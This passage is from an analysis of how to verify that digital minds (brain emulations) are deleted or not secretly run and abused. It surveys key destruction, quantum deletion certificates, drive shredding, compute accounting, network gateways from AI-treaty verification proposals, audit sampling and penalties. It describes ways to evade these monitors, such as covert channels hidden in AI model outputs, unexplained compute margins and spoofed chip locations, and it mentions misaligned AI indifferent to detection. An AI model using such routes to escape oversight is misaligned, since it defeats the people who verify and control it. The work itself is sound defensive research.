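If each of the nearly 7,000 servers in the example had one 30-terabyte flash drive, their combined reported capacity would be about 200 petabytes. Unreported space of 6% to 25% would add roughly 12 to 50 petabytes, enough for at least one complete copy of the emulation. Newer drives may have different amounts of spare space. An operator would probably have to modify the drives' controllers to store a mind there deliberately, but it owns the drives and may have years to prepare.

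Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, explain that the controller knows where these hidden blocks are and can make them readable again at any time. Computers can send a TRIM command to tell a drive which data it no longer needs, but Ahn and Lee expect manufacturers to rarely erase that data because each erasure shortens the drive's life. Scrubbing, another technique, sets the old memory cells to a uniform level, but later researchers recovered some of the data. Ahn and Lee propose checking an erased block by counting how many of its bits differ from the original data, so checking the deletion of a digital mind this way would require a copy of the mind.

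Diesburg suggests that manufacturers let users read the raw contents of a drive, including the hidden parts, without changing them. Until drives like that are common, a verifier could require AI servers to have no flash drives of their own, or could remove the drives before the test and shred them.

### Erasing the key

Encryption lets a system delete data without finding every copy. Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, applied this to backup tapes, which many organisations kept for ever in a cellar or at another site. Their system encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. To delete the file, the system erases the key. This makes every copy unreadable, so nobody has to fetch the tapes.

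The key must be available only to the system. Boneh and Lipton point out that with ordinary encryption, the file's owner keeps the key and a court could force the owner to reveal it. In their system, not even the owner can recover a deleted file.

For a digital mind, trusted hardware could take the place of the backup system:

1. A protected chip generates a key before anyone loads the mind's first state.
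2. The chip encrypts every state that leaves it and shares the key only with approved machines, as described earlier.
3. To delete the mind, every chip that holds the key erases it and the mind's unencrypted state, and adds a signed entry to the log.

The operator may then have any number of encrypted 10-petabyte copies, including on hidden drives, but cannot use any of them as long as nobody has broken into the chips.

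An operator could still answer random questions about the encrypted blocks after the key was gone. A court that wanted proof that a mind still existed would therefore also need a chip's signed statement that it held the key.

Timothy May objected that keys are data too, so the method "just transfers the problem" to another set of data (quoted in Back 1996, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list). The new problem is much smaller, since a typical key has 32 bytes, but it is of the same kind. If an unprotected computer has ever held the key, the operator could have written it on paper.

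### Backups of the key

A mind whose key exists in only one chip dies if that chip fails, but keeping many backups makes the key hard to erase.

Li and Ni (2023), in *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage*, keep each file's key inside an SGX enclave and delete the file by destroying the enclave. A power cut could also destroy the enclave, and the key with it. Sealing the key to disk would preserve it, but the operator could then restore the key after the deletion unless the enclave's program used a monotonic counter or a witnessed log to prevent this.

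The file that holds all the keys in Boneh and Lipton's system also needs a backup, which creates a similar difficulty. At every backup, the system encrypts this file with a new master key and erases the old master key. A deleted file's key therefore remains readable on the previous tape until the next backup. With daily backups, a deletion takes up to 24 hours to become permanent. The log for a digital mind should record a deletion as complete only after the last backup of the key has become unreadable.

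The master key can be kept on paper or entrusted to a group of outside organisations. Boneh and Lipton suggest secret sharing, in which any k of l organisations can recover the key but a smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose ten organisations hold shares of a mind's key and any four can rebuild it. The key survives the loss of six shares, but deletion works only if at least seven organisations honestly erase theirs. If rebuilding takes seven shares, four honest erasures are enough, but accidentally losing four shares would also kill the mind. In general, the key can survive the loss of l − k shares, and deleting it requires l − k + 1 organisations to honestly erase theirs.

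Keys can also expire on a fixed date. The computer scientist Radia Perlman calls an organisation that manages such keys an "ephemerizer". According to her paper *File System Design with Assured Delete*, an ephemerizer would need about 10,000 public keys to offer an expiry date for every day of the next 30 years. All the ephemerizer's customers could share the same keys, even if they did not trust one another.

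Expiry dates on keys would limit how far an operator could roll a mind back. In one of Boneh and Lipton's examples, the system creates a new key every month and remembers the last twelve expired ones, so copies more than a year old become unreadable. A rollback could then erase at most about a year of the mind's life. But an operator could kill the mind by pausing it until all its keys had expired, and the log would record only a long pause. The organisations that hold the keys would need a rule for extending them whenever they stopped hearing from a mind.

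### What existed before the key

Erasing a key affects only the data that the key encrypts. Boneh and Lipton acknowledge that in their system, a user who moves or copies a file creates a new file without this protection. The equivalent for a digital mind might be a crash report that contains part of its memory, or a test copy that an engineer made before the protected chips were ready.

For an emulation, the most important unprotected data is likely to be the original brain scan. Engineers could use it to rebuild the person even if all later encryption keys were destroyed. If the laboratory preserved the brain tissue, someone might also be able to scan it again with better equipment. The microscopes could encrypt each image as they record it, so that only protected chips could read the scan, but this would not protect scans that already exist.

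Li and Ni's system has the same gap. The customer sends an unencrypted file to the cloud company, whose enclave then encrypts it. The customer can confirm the encryption by checking random blocks with a zero-knowledge proof, but the company could have copied the file on arrival. Li and Ni assume that the company honours its agreement, and aim mainly to protect against outside attackers and dishonest employees. The company also pays a deposit, which it loses if the customer can show that the encrypted file has leaked, but it would not lose the deposit for secretly keeping the unencrypted original.

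A verifier who relies on key destruction has to examine the mind's whole history. The log should show when a chip created the key, which state it first encrypted, and where that state came from. A signed entry from the day of deletion is useful only if those earlier entries exist and are true. The history might be short enough to check for a mind that engineers designed inside protected hardware, but there may be no way to check it for someone whose scan passed through three companies before anyone logged it.

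### Encrypted copies and later code-breaking

An encrypted copy may still exist when its encryption can be broken. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out that an adversary can store encrypted data until computers become faster or somebody solves the mathematical problem that protects it. Boneh and Lipton recognised this danger because organisations keep backup tapes for so long. They recommended longer keys than people normally used, such as the 224-bit key obtained by applying the triple DES cipher twice.

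Ordinary DES, a government standard in the 1990s, had a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a key in 56 hours. If someone had encrypted a mind with DES in 1996 and "deleted" it by erasing the key, anyone with a copy of the encrypted data and such a machine could have brought the mind back two years later.

Trying every possible 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe, even at a billion billion attempts per second. Modern encryption is more likely to fail because somebody discovers a flaw in the cipher or breaks the public-key method that protects the key. A private key can in principle be calculated from its public key, so erasing the private key only makes it very hard to recover. A large quantum computer could do this calculation for the public-key methods that most of the internet has relied on for decades. In one of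 Boneh and Lipton's designs, each tape contains the master key encrypted with an outside server's public key. A person who had kept the tape could use such a computer to recover the master key and everything it protects. Newer public-key methods are meant to resist quantum computers, but they have had less testing.

A random key as long as the data, used only once, would remove the danger. No advance in mathematics or computing would then let anyone recover the data without the key. But the 10-petabyte emulation would need a key of the same size, and the operator would have to prove that it had erased the whole key.

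Encryption that holds for fifty years is enough for most data, because old invoices and passwords lose their value. A stored mind stays complete however old it is, so someone who asks to be erased for fear of what a future owner might do to them would have to trust that nobody breaks the encryption for as long as a copy survives.

### Certificates from quantum data

Quantum mechanics allows storage in which reading the data damages it. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf describe a protocol that uses this to prove deletion. It writes each bit to a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, in either the rectilinear or the diagonal basis. Measuring a qubit in the basis it was written in gives the right value, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random value and destroys the original.

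1. The user writes the message in the rectilinear basis and scatters check bits, written in the diagonal basis, among the message bits.
2. The user sends all the qubits to a server and keeps a secret list of the check bits' positions and values.
3. To delete the message, the server measures every qubit in the diagonal basis and publishes the results.
4. The user compares the published values with the list.

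The server's measurements destroy the message. If the server had secretly read the message earlier, it would have disturbed any check bits it read in the process, and each of those would have a 50% chance of being wrong.

Suppose the message has a million bits and the user adds 1,000 check bits. The protocol's formulas give the following odds for a server that measures individual qubits:

| Share of the qubits the server secretly read | Chance that the user doesn't notice |
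|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 2^1000 |
| 1% | about 0.7% |
| 0.01% | about 95% |
| A single qubit | 99.95% |

Quantum key distribution, which lets two people create a shared secret key, once had the same weakness against an eavesdropper who wanted only a few bits. The two people can fix this by discussing in public how much an eavesdropper might have learned, then shortening their key until the eavesdropper knows nothing useful about it. A user who stores data would have to hold this discussion with their own future self, which would require keeping a secret that is longer than the message. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf leave open whether the problem can be fixed another way.

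In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a scheme that combines encryption with proof of deletion. Once the holder of the data has produced a valid deletion certificate, it cannot recover the message even if it later obtains the decryption key, which would be enough to read an ordinary encrypted copy.

None of this helps with a mind that has already run on ordinary computers. The operator has already had its state as ordinary bits, and a certificate about qubits does not cover copies of those. (Christiano's quantum design for preventing forks has the same limit with earlier copies.)

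Quantum certificates would suit data that somebody stores but never uses, such as an emergency backup of a mind's key. Suppose an outside organisation holds a 256-bit key as qubits, mixed with 64 check bits, and the operator's chips never fail, so nobody needs the backup. When the mind asks for deletion, the organisation measures the qubits and publishes the results, which show that it almost certainly never read the key. Reading a few bits would not help it, because it would still have to guess the rest. If it measured 220 of the 320 qubits, it would typically learn about 176 bits of the key and have less than one chance in a hundred billion of passing the check. This calculation assumes an attacker who measures the qubits one at a time, and more sophisticated attacks might do better.

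The certificate also doesn't show whether whoever prepared the qubits, and so must have known the key, kept a copy of it. A protected chip could generate the key and prepare the qubits, but then the proof would also depend on that chip. No existing device can store qubits reliably for years, and an encrypted copy of the whole emulation would need 80 quadrillion qubits.

### Shredding the drives

Physical destruction avoids most of the problems with deleting data by software. Diesburg says that deletion methods may fail, but lists melting, acid and degaussing (exposure to a strong magnetic field) as exceptions. Degaussing works only on magnetic disks, since flash memory stores data as electric charge.

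*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the standards agency NIST as SP 800-88, is the main American guidance. Its latest revision, from September 2025, replaced a 2014 version. The guidelines define sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", which does not guarantee that recovery is impossible. Of the three levels they distinguish, clearing protects against simple recovery tools, purging should also protect against laboratory recovery, and destruction leaves the drive unusable.

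The new version focuses less on treating individual drives and more on how an organisation should run a sanitization programme. According to NIST's summary of the changes (2025), it leaves most technical details to other standards, such as IEEE 2883 and the National Security Agency's specifications. Key destruction is an exception: the guidance now covers how to erase keys and when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. According to NIST's bulletin on the revision, the guidance also covers trust in the manufacturer's implementation of clearing and purging, which matters because a drive can report a successful erasure that never happened.

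A deletion order for the example emulation might involve these steps:

1. The verifier records the serial number of every drive when it enters the data centre.
2. The operator logs each move, and the verifier's seals and cameras confirm the entries.
3. On the day of the deletion, an inspector compares the drives with the list.
4. The inspector watches a machine shred all 330 drives and signs a certificate for each one.
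5. The operator adds the certificates to the log.

An operator could put the right labels on the wrong drives. To prevent this, the inspector could connect the drives to an isolated computer minutes before shredding them and request 300 random blocks of the mind's last logged state. Correct blocks would serve as a proof of existence, showing that these drives contained the mind.

The size of the fragments matters because modern disks store data very densely. A 30-terabyte hard drive holds roughly 300 megabytes per square millimetre, so a fragment two millimetres across could contain about a gigabyte, enough to describe 10 million to 100 million synapses. Reading it would take a well-equipped laboratory and a long time, and nobody could rebuild a person from one fragment. If the drives were encrypted and the key was gone, the fragments would be useless.

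Custody records are the weakest part of this method. Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2025 draft assumes that an organisation can correctly identify where its information is, and warns that an organisation that doesn't do this will probably lose control of some drives. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital disposing of old computers, which has no reason to deceive itself. But the operator of a digital mind may have left a drive off the list on purpose, so the records would have to go back to the day the mind's data first became readable.

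The draft also advises organisations to consult their records officers before they sanitize anything, in case a law requires them to keep the data. A similar check would be more important for a mind. Deletion can't be undone if the method works, so before the inspector starts the shredder, someone independent should confirm that the person agreed to it or a court ordered it, and that the order names the right copies.

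| Method | Main assumption | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of secure erasure | The verifier knows the machine's full capacity, and any helper is too slow to answer in time | This machine's memory had no room for the mind during the test | That no copy exists on another machine or in a flash drive's spare blocks |
| Key destruction | Protected chips encrypted every state from the beginning, every usable copy of the key is gone, and the cipher stays secure | The remaining encrypted copies are unreadable | That nobody kept the brain scan, an early unencrypted state or a copy of the key |
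| Quantum certified deletion | The data stayed in quantum form and nobody needed to use it | The holder almost certainly did not read most of the data and can no longer do so | Anything about ordinary copies, including every state that has run on an ordinary computer |
| Physical destruction with custody records | The records include every drive that ever held the mind | The listed drives are beyond practical recovery | That no unlisted drive exists and nobody copied the data over a network |

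## Minds run on hardware outside the log

A log covers only registered hardware, the computers that the operator has declared to the verifier. Even if every entry were true and complete, somebody could run a mind on an unregistered computer and the log would not show it.

The operator might secretly buy a second set of computers. A thief might start a stolen state, or a former employee might start an old one from before the protected chips arrived. The thief wouldn't need to disguise the state on an unregistered machine. On a registered one, the state's hash would match one already logged for another mind, but the thief could change a single synapse first, which would change the hash and make the stolen person look newly scanned. A registry would therefore need evidence of where each new mind came from, such as signed records from the laboratory that made the scan.

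A mind could also leave for a country outside the scheme. Uploading the example emulation's 10 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about nine days. Baker and colleagues point out that any state with a lot of AI computing could misuse it or rent it to somebody who has promised to follow the rules. They suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative states, with sanctions as further pressure. Those measures depend on only a few countries being able to supply the chips.

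Finally, an operator can use a registered machine for undeclared work. A company might report that it uses its chips to answer customers' questions, but also run a mind on the spare capacity. Technology can help more with this problem than with the others, because the verifier knows where the machines are and roughly how much they can compute.

### Accounting for every operation

Compute accounting tracks computing power as a company's books track money. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how it would work for a treaty that limits the training of large AI models. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. After the verifier checks the register, the data centre shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

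The same calculation puts a limit on hidden experience. If U is the number of operations that the verifier cannot explain, and c is the number needed to run a mind for one simulated second, then

hidden subjective time ≤ U / c

Suppose a data centre has 200,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, or 2 × 10^20 in total. The example emulation needs 10^18 operations per second to run in real time. If the verifier can explain 99.9% of the computing, the remaining 0.1% is 2 × 10^17 operations per second. Over a year, the operator could use this to give one hidden mind 73 subjective days, either by running it at a fifth of real-time speed all year or by running it in real time for 73 days.

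Memory sets an even tighter limit for this emulation. The chips have 100 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 20 petabytes in total, and the emulation's state would take up 10 petabytes. If the verifier can also account for what is in 99.9% of this memory, the operator has only 20 terabytes left for the hidden state and would have to keep nearly all of it on disks. Reading a full 30-terabyte disk at 250 megabytes per second takes about 33 hours. If every step of the simulation used the whole state, the thousand steps in one simulated second would take nearly four years.

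These limits would reassure a verifier only while minds took a lot of computing resources to run. The value of c has to be the resources needed by the most efficient program anyone has for running the mind, which may be far less than the operator's declared program needs. The table shows how much subjective time the operator could hide in each calendar year if engineers found a way to run a mind with a thousandth of the processing power and memory.

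| Share of processing unexplained | Example emulation | Mind a thousand times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 0.1% | 73 days | 200 years |
| 0.001% | 17.5 hours | 2 years |

The unexplained memory would hold only two of the minds that need less computation at once, but each could run at a hundred times real speed, so the total would still be 200 years. If the computation needed to run a mind halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years. A mind that engineers designed from scratch might need that little from the start. To bring the hidden total back down to 73 days a year, the verifier would have to explain all but one operation in a million.

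The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. If an emulation needs 10^22 operations per second, as in the more detailed brain model, the unexplained 0.1% would be enough to run it for about ten minutes a year.

A verifier may not be able to account for as much as 99.9% of computing capacity, because honest operators also lose computing time to faults. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's experience of training a language model that 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. If each failure put one chip out of use for a day, failures alone would take up about 0.05% of the capacity. An operator could also report that a chip had failed and secretly keep using it, so inspectors would have to test a sample of the chips reported as broken.

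Baker and colleagues suggest checking the register with sensors that measure the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. The verifier would become suspicious if the declared work seemed unusually slow, or if the chips used more power than that work required. These sensors allow only a rough estimate of what a chip is doing, so small undeclared jobs could fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months. That would include the example emulation, whose state fills the memory of a hundred thousand chips, but not the cheaper mind, which would fit on a hundred.

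### Watching the cables

The verifier can also watch what enters and leaves the data centre. Rival states would not trust monitoring chips that the other side had made, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system in which each side needs to trust only its own devices. Simple optical parts copy the signals so that each side can check the other's work. One such part, the fibre splitter, is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one continues into both. It has no electronics in which to hide anything, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

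Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway built around these splitters:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. A device called an active warden overwrites any part of a packet's header that could carry a secret message, such as an arbitrary port number. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
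3. When the warden needs random numbers, a device from each side commits to a number before either reveals one. The gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
4. The verifier's device hashes the contents of the packets and sends out only the hashes.
5. The operator's device changes the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's device was using it to leak secrets.
6. Splitters give each side a copy of what the other has sent. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, and the verifier confirms that the operator has not altered them.

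The sealed audit computers described earlier can rerun a random sample of the work afterwards. The draft also explains how to do this on fast chips that the verifier does not trust. A small trusted device gives the fast chip the inputs but not the result the operator has claimed, then compares the two results itself. A compromised chip cannot fake a match without access to the claimed result.

Short messages need extra protection. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an attacker with one specialised chip could recover any meaningful message of fewer than about seven tokens from its hash by guessing for a month. A digital mind's answer to a yes-or-no question would be much shorter. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent the attack.

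By mid-2026, engineers had built many of the parts but not the complete system.

| Part | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Splitters and devices that copy network traffic | In commercial use. The stock exchange company Deutsche Börse has used 60 such copying devices in Frankfurt. |
| Active warden | Researchers built one from a reprogrammed network switch. Nobody has made the version with fixed circuits that the draft calls for. |
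| Complete gateway | A design, with a simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. |
| Exact rerun of a language model | Cankaya demonstrated it in software for a model with 4 billion parameters. |
| Sealed audit computers from rival makers | A design. Arms-control researchers have developed simpler systems for checking nuclear warheads. |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Specialists would then have to try to defeat it.

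The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but it would not prevent the work itself. Stopping the results is nearly as good when a company is secretly training an AI model, since the finished model has to leave the building to be of much use elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 GPUs could still smuggle out about 40 megabits per second through small variations in the text its AI models produce. At that rate, smuggling out a 1-terabyte model would take under three days, while the example emulation's state would take 63 years.

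A hidden mind can be useful to its operator without leaving the building. If speech carries about 40 bits per second, a channel of 40 megabits per second could carry the words of a million people talking at once. Making the AI models' output exactly reproducible would remove most of this channel, but the draft describes closing every physical leak, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply, as unrealistic. Its goal is to keep these leaks below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, copying a 1-terabyte model out would take more than 250 years, but the same channel could carry the speech of 25 people. Somebody who kept a mind only to torment it would not need to send any data out.

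Taps inside the building would reveal more. The draft suggests monitoring the traffic in and out of individual pods of a few hundred chips. The example emulation would span hundreds of pods, and its neurons would constantly send signals from pod to pod, so running it would produce a lot of traffic that the operator would have to explain.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic itself. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections, but its connection to everything else is only fast enough for text. They intend this to prevent large training runs, but it would also prevent an emulation from running across many such groups at any useful speed. The mind that needs less hardware would fit inside a single group, since 128 chips have about 13 terabytes of memory.

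### Encrypted work

Taps are much less useful if the traffic is encrypted. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would need either unencrypted data or the keys, and that sharing keys could weaken the data centre's security. Cankaya and colleagues would place the gateway just inside the point where the data centre decrypts traffic from the internet. If the internal links were encrypted too, the operator would store their keys, and the sealed audit computers would use them after those keys had been retired. Both sides might have to generate the keys together, because an operator who chose them alone could hide messages in them.

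Homomorphic encryption, which Christiano suggests for his secure home, creates a harder case because it lets a program work on encrypted data without decrypting it. An operator could declare a mind run this way as a customer's private calculation. The auditors could rerun the calculation and get exactly the declared output without discovering that it was a person.

This method needs a lot of computing power, which offers some protection. At Christiano's guess of a 100- to 1,000-fold slowdown, running one copy of the example emulation in real time would take between 100,000 and a million of the chips assumed above. A verifier would probably want to know more about a private calculation of that size. The mind that needs less computing power would take only 100 to 1,000 chips and attract much less attention.

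Confidential virtual machines hide a customer's work at a far lower cost. A cloud company that rents them out may not know that a customer is running a mind. The verifier could require large customers to attest which programs they run, or to give their keys to the sealed audit computers. The same rule would apply to people who live in encrypted homes by choice, since the encryption that keeps operators out of their homes also hides prisoners from inspectors.

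It may be possible to protect both by examining the program and leaving the state encrypted. Auditors could confirm, without reading the mind's thoughts, that the program lets the mind pause itself, refuse visitors and contact somebody outside. They would also have to make sure that the operator could not block the messages.

### How many victims a sample can miss

The audits would cover only a sample of the work. The statistics are the same as in spot checks for missing blocks in a stored file. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records break the rules. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.1%, however large the data centre is.

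Audits therefore need little computing power. An example in the draft has 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day. Dedicating 100 of those GPUs to zero-knowledge proofs would let the operator prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. A day without a failure would rule out a violation rate above 0.028%, even though the operator had proved only one request in 1.6 million. The calculation uses measurements from a fairly small language model. For a model a hundred times larger, the draft's estimate is 1,000 GPUs for the same guarantee.

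A treaty on dangerous AI could tolerate a low rate of violations, because a state that hid 1% of its computing might be unable to train a dangerous model with it. But each mistreated mind is a separate victim. If an auditor checks 300 out of a million registered minds and finds no mistreatment, nearly 10,000 of the million could still be suffering. If only one mind were mistreated, the auditor would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

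Repeating the audit every day would still leave most minds unchecked for years. At 300 random checks a day, each of the million minds would wait an average of nine years to be checked, with about a 10% chance of being checked in any one year. Audits could also miss brief abuse. If an auditor checked 300 random hours from one mind's year, the chance of including the one hour in which somebody tortured it would be 3.4%.

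Random checks should therefore be only part of the audit. Auditors could look first at minds whose log entries show frequent rollbacks or unexplained gaps. A mind could also request a check, if its program sent the request to the witnesses with its ordinary log entries. The program would have to stop if it received no reply, since the operator could otherwise discard the request. This would help a mind that knew it was being mistreated, but not one that the operator had reset before it could complain.

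The calculations also assume that the auditor recognises every violation and never raises a false alarm. Suppose the auditor makes 11,000 checks a day, of which 0.1% produce a false alarm and 0.01% uncover real mistreatment. There would then be ten false alarms for every real one. In the discussion below *A system overview*, one critic argues that a cheat could keep violations rare enough to blend in with the false alarms, until the verifier learned to ignore all alarms. The critic doubts that any engineering could fix this. A second, more thorough check of each alarm would reduce the problem, but for a digital mind that might mean reading its private thoughts or running it again.

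### Finding undeclared hardware

Sampling reveals nothing about undeclared computers. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their paper. A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that the proposal would fail if a government could build data centres without the verifier knowing, so both sides would at least need a chip-tracking method they trusted. Someone replied in agreement and called the solutions more political than technological.

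Baker and colleagues do consider the problem. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

- security features inside the AI chips
- taps on the network
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The technical layers deal with hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or by using chips and servers that won't run without approval. The other layers rely on people. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and searches of suspicious sites as supplements, because an operator could build underground or underwater, or divide the work among many small sites.

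Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so there are fewer places to watch. Inspectors could begin by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. Future chips might prove their approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a chip in Asia cannot reply to a server in Europe as quickly as a nearby chip can. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

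Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, but Baker and colleagues say their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. According to Cankaya and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues at Oxford (2025) proposes "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic. Inspectors would have to find a cluster before they could put such a perimeter around it.

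All three reports concern AI treaties, which can ignore small amounts of hardware. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 0.1% of them went missing, that would be about 4,000 chips. They would have far too little memory for the example emulation, but they could run 40 of the minds that need less hardware, each at a hundred times real speed, for a total of 4,000 subjective years per calendar year.

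A single mind that needs relatively little computing power would still need about a hundred chips, or 13 servers with eight chips each, which would fit in a basement. Baker and colleagues suggest that a tracking scheme might exempt people who own only a few chips, to avoid much of the intrusion into ordinary computing. If a law to protect digital minds had the same exemption, somebody could hold a mind captive at home on untracked chips.

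Small operations also have few potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built the data centres. Two people might be enough to look after 13 servers. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce human staff even in large projects. An operator with hidden minds could make them do the work, and reset any that seemed to want to report the operation. The people who delivered the chips or installed the power supply might still notice something, but they might not know what the machines were for.

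### When the threat of punishment works

A verifier does not have to find every hidden mind if operators expect to lose more than they gain by hiding one. The draft borrows this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied "covert adversaries", attackers who want to cheat but also want to avoid being caught. The threat of punishment deters such an attacker when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

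Suppose a company could make $10 million by secretly running a mind. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion if the chance of detection is 1%, but only $50 million if the chance is 20%.

The chance of catching an operator grows over time, because the verifier only has to succeed once. An operator with a 5% chance of being caught each month has a 95% chance of being caught within five years, if the monthly chances are independent. This is why the draft considers several imperfect detection methods useful in combination, even though a determined attacker could defeat any one of them.

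The formula works best for a company that wants money and can pay a large fine. A government that holds a copied dissident, or somebody who wants revenge, may value the prisoner more than anything a court could take away. A small company could go bankrupt before paying a billion-dollar penalty, and the people who ran it might then start another. Baker and colleagues note that sanctions and other punishments between states hurt both sides, so an operator may doubt that its government's rivals will impose them. One of the draft's commenters adds that a misaligned AI system might not care about being caught.

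The chance of detecting undeclared servers is also very uncertain. An auditor can calculate the chance of detecting a violation on registered machines from the number of random checks, but finding undeclared ones depends on whether neighbours, suppliers or former employees report them. No realistic penalty will deter an operator who believes the chance of detection is close to zero.

Severe penalties could also put hidden minds in more danger. A mind on an undeclared machine is the main evidence against its operator, who can destroy it in seconds by erasing the encryption key, leaving no body to find. The law could reduce the penalty for operators who handed over hidden minds unharmed, and reduce it further for those who came forward before an investigation began. This would weaken the deterrent somewhat, since an operator could cheat for years and then confess. But without such an offer,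 an operator facing inspection might delete the mind to avoid the penalty.

### The incentive to leave

Monitoring could also make the problem worse by driving operators away from registered machines. In the discussion of *A system overview*, a critic argues that rerunning a calculation exactly is much harder than the draft suggests. Every part of the system has to behave the same way each time, including the mathematical software, the communication between chips and the handling of data. A single unpredictable component can change the result, and any software update might introduce one. The critic expects that operators would have to give up many of their fastest tools, and that honest and dishonest operators alike would then move their work to unmonitored computers.

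Cankaya replied that most of the software for running language models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. In his tests, the only real randomness came from operations whose order depended on which processor finished first. An auditor mainly needs to know the order in which the chips added up their numbers, and that order reveals very little about the company's secrets. He also pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its V4 model's code fully deterministic, and that developers have their own reason to want deterministic code, since it makes training more stable.

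The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them. A model changes at every step of its training, so each step depends on all the earlier ones, and the critic saw no way to check a random sample without a lot of computation.

A digital mind is more like a model in training, because its state also changes at every step. But an auditor who had the hashes of two consecutive states could check how a few hundred neurons changed between them without rerunning the mind from the beginning. The operator would have to save both states, and the software would have to be deterministic. Nobody has written the software for a human emulation, so its developers could make it deterministic from the start, which should be easier than changing programs that thousands of companies already use.

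Even cheap monitoring gives operators some reason to use undeclared machines. The target in Cankaya's draft is for monitoring to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Suppose an operator spends $1 billion a year on computing, and undeclared machines have a 5% chance of being discovered each year. If monitoring adds 1%, moving everything to undeclared machines saves $10 million a year, and the fine has to exceed $200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that saving. If monitoring adds 10%, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. Slower communication between protected chips could add much more to the cost for an operator who wants to run minds very fast.

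Governments could also encourage registration by allowing companies to sell a digital mind's work only if it came with a recent receipt from the log, much as shops can refuse timber without proof that it was harvested legally. Customers would then have a reason to avoid hidden minds even if inspectors never found the machines running them. An operator could still pass off a hidden mind's work as that of a registered one, so auditors would have to compare the amount of work sold under each registration with how long that mind had been running. The rule would not help minds whose work nobody intended to sell.
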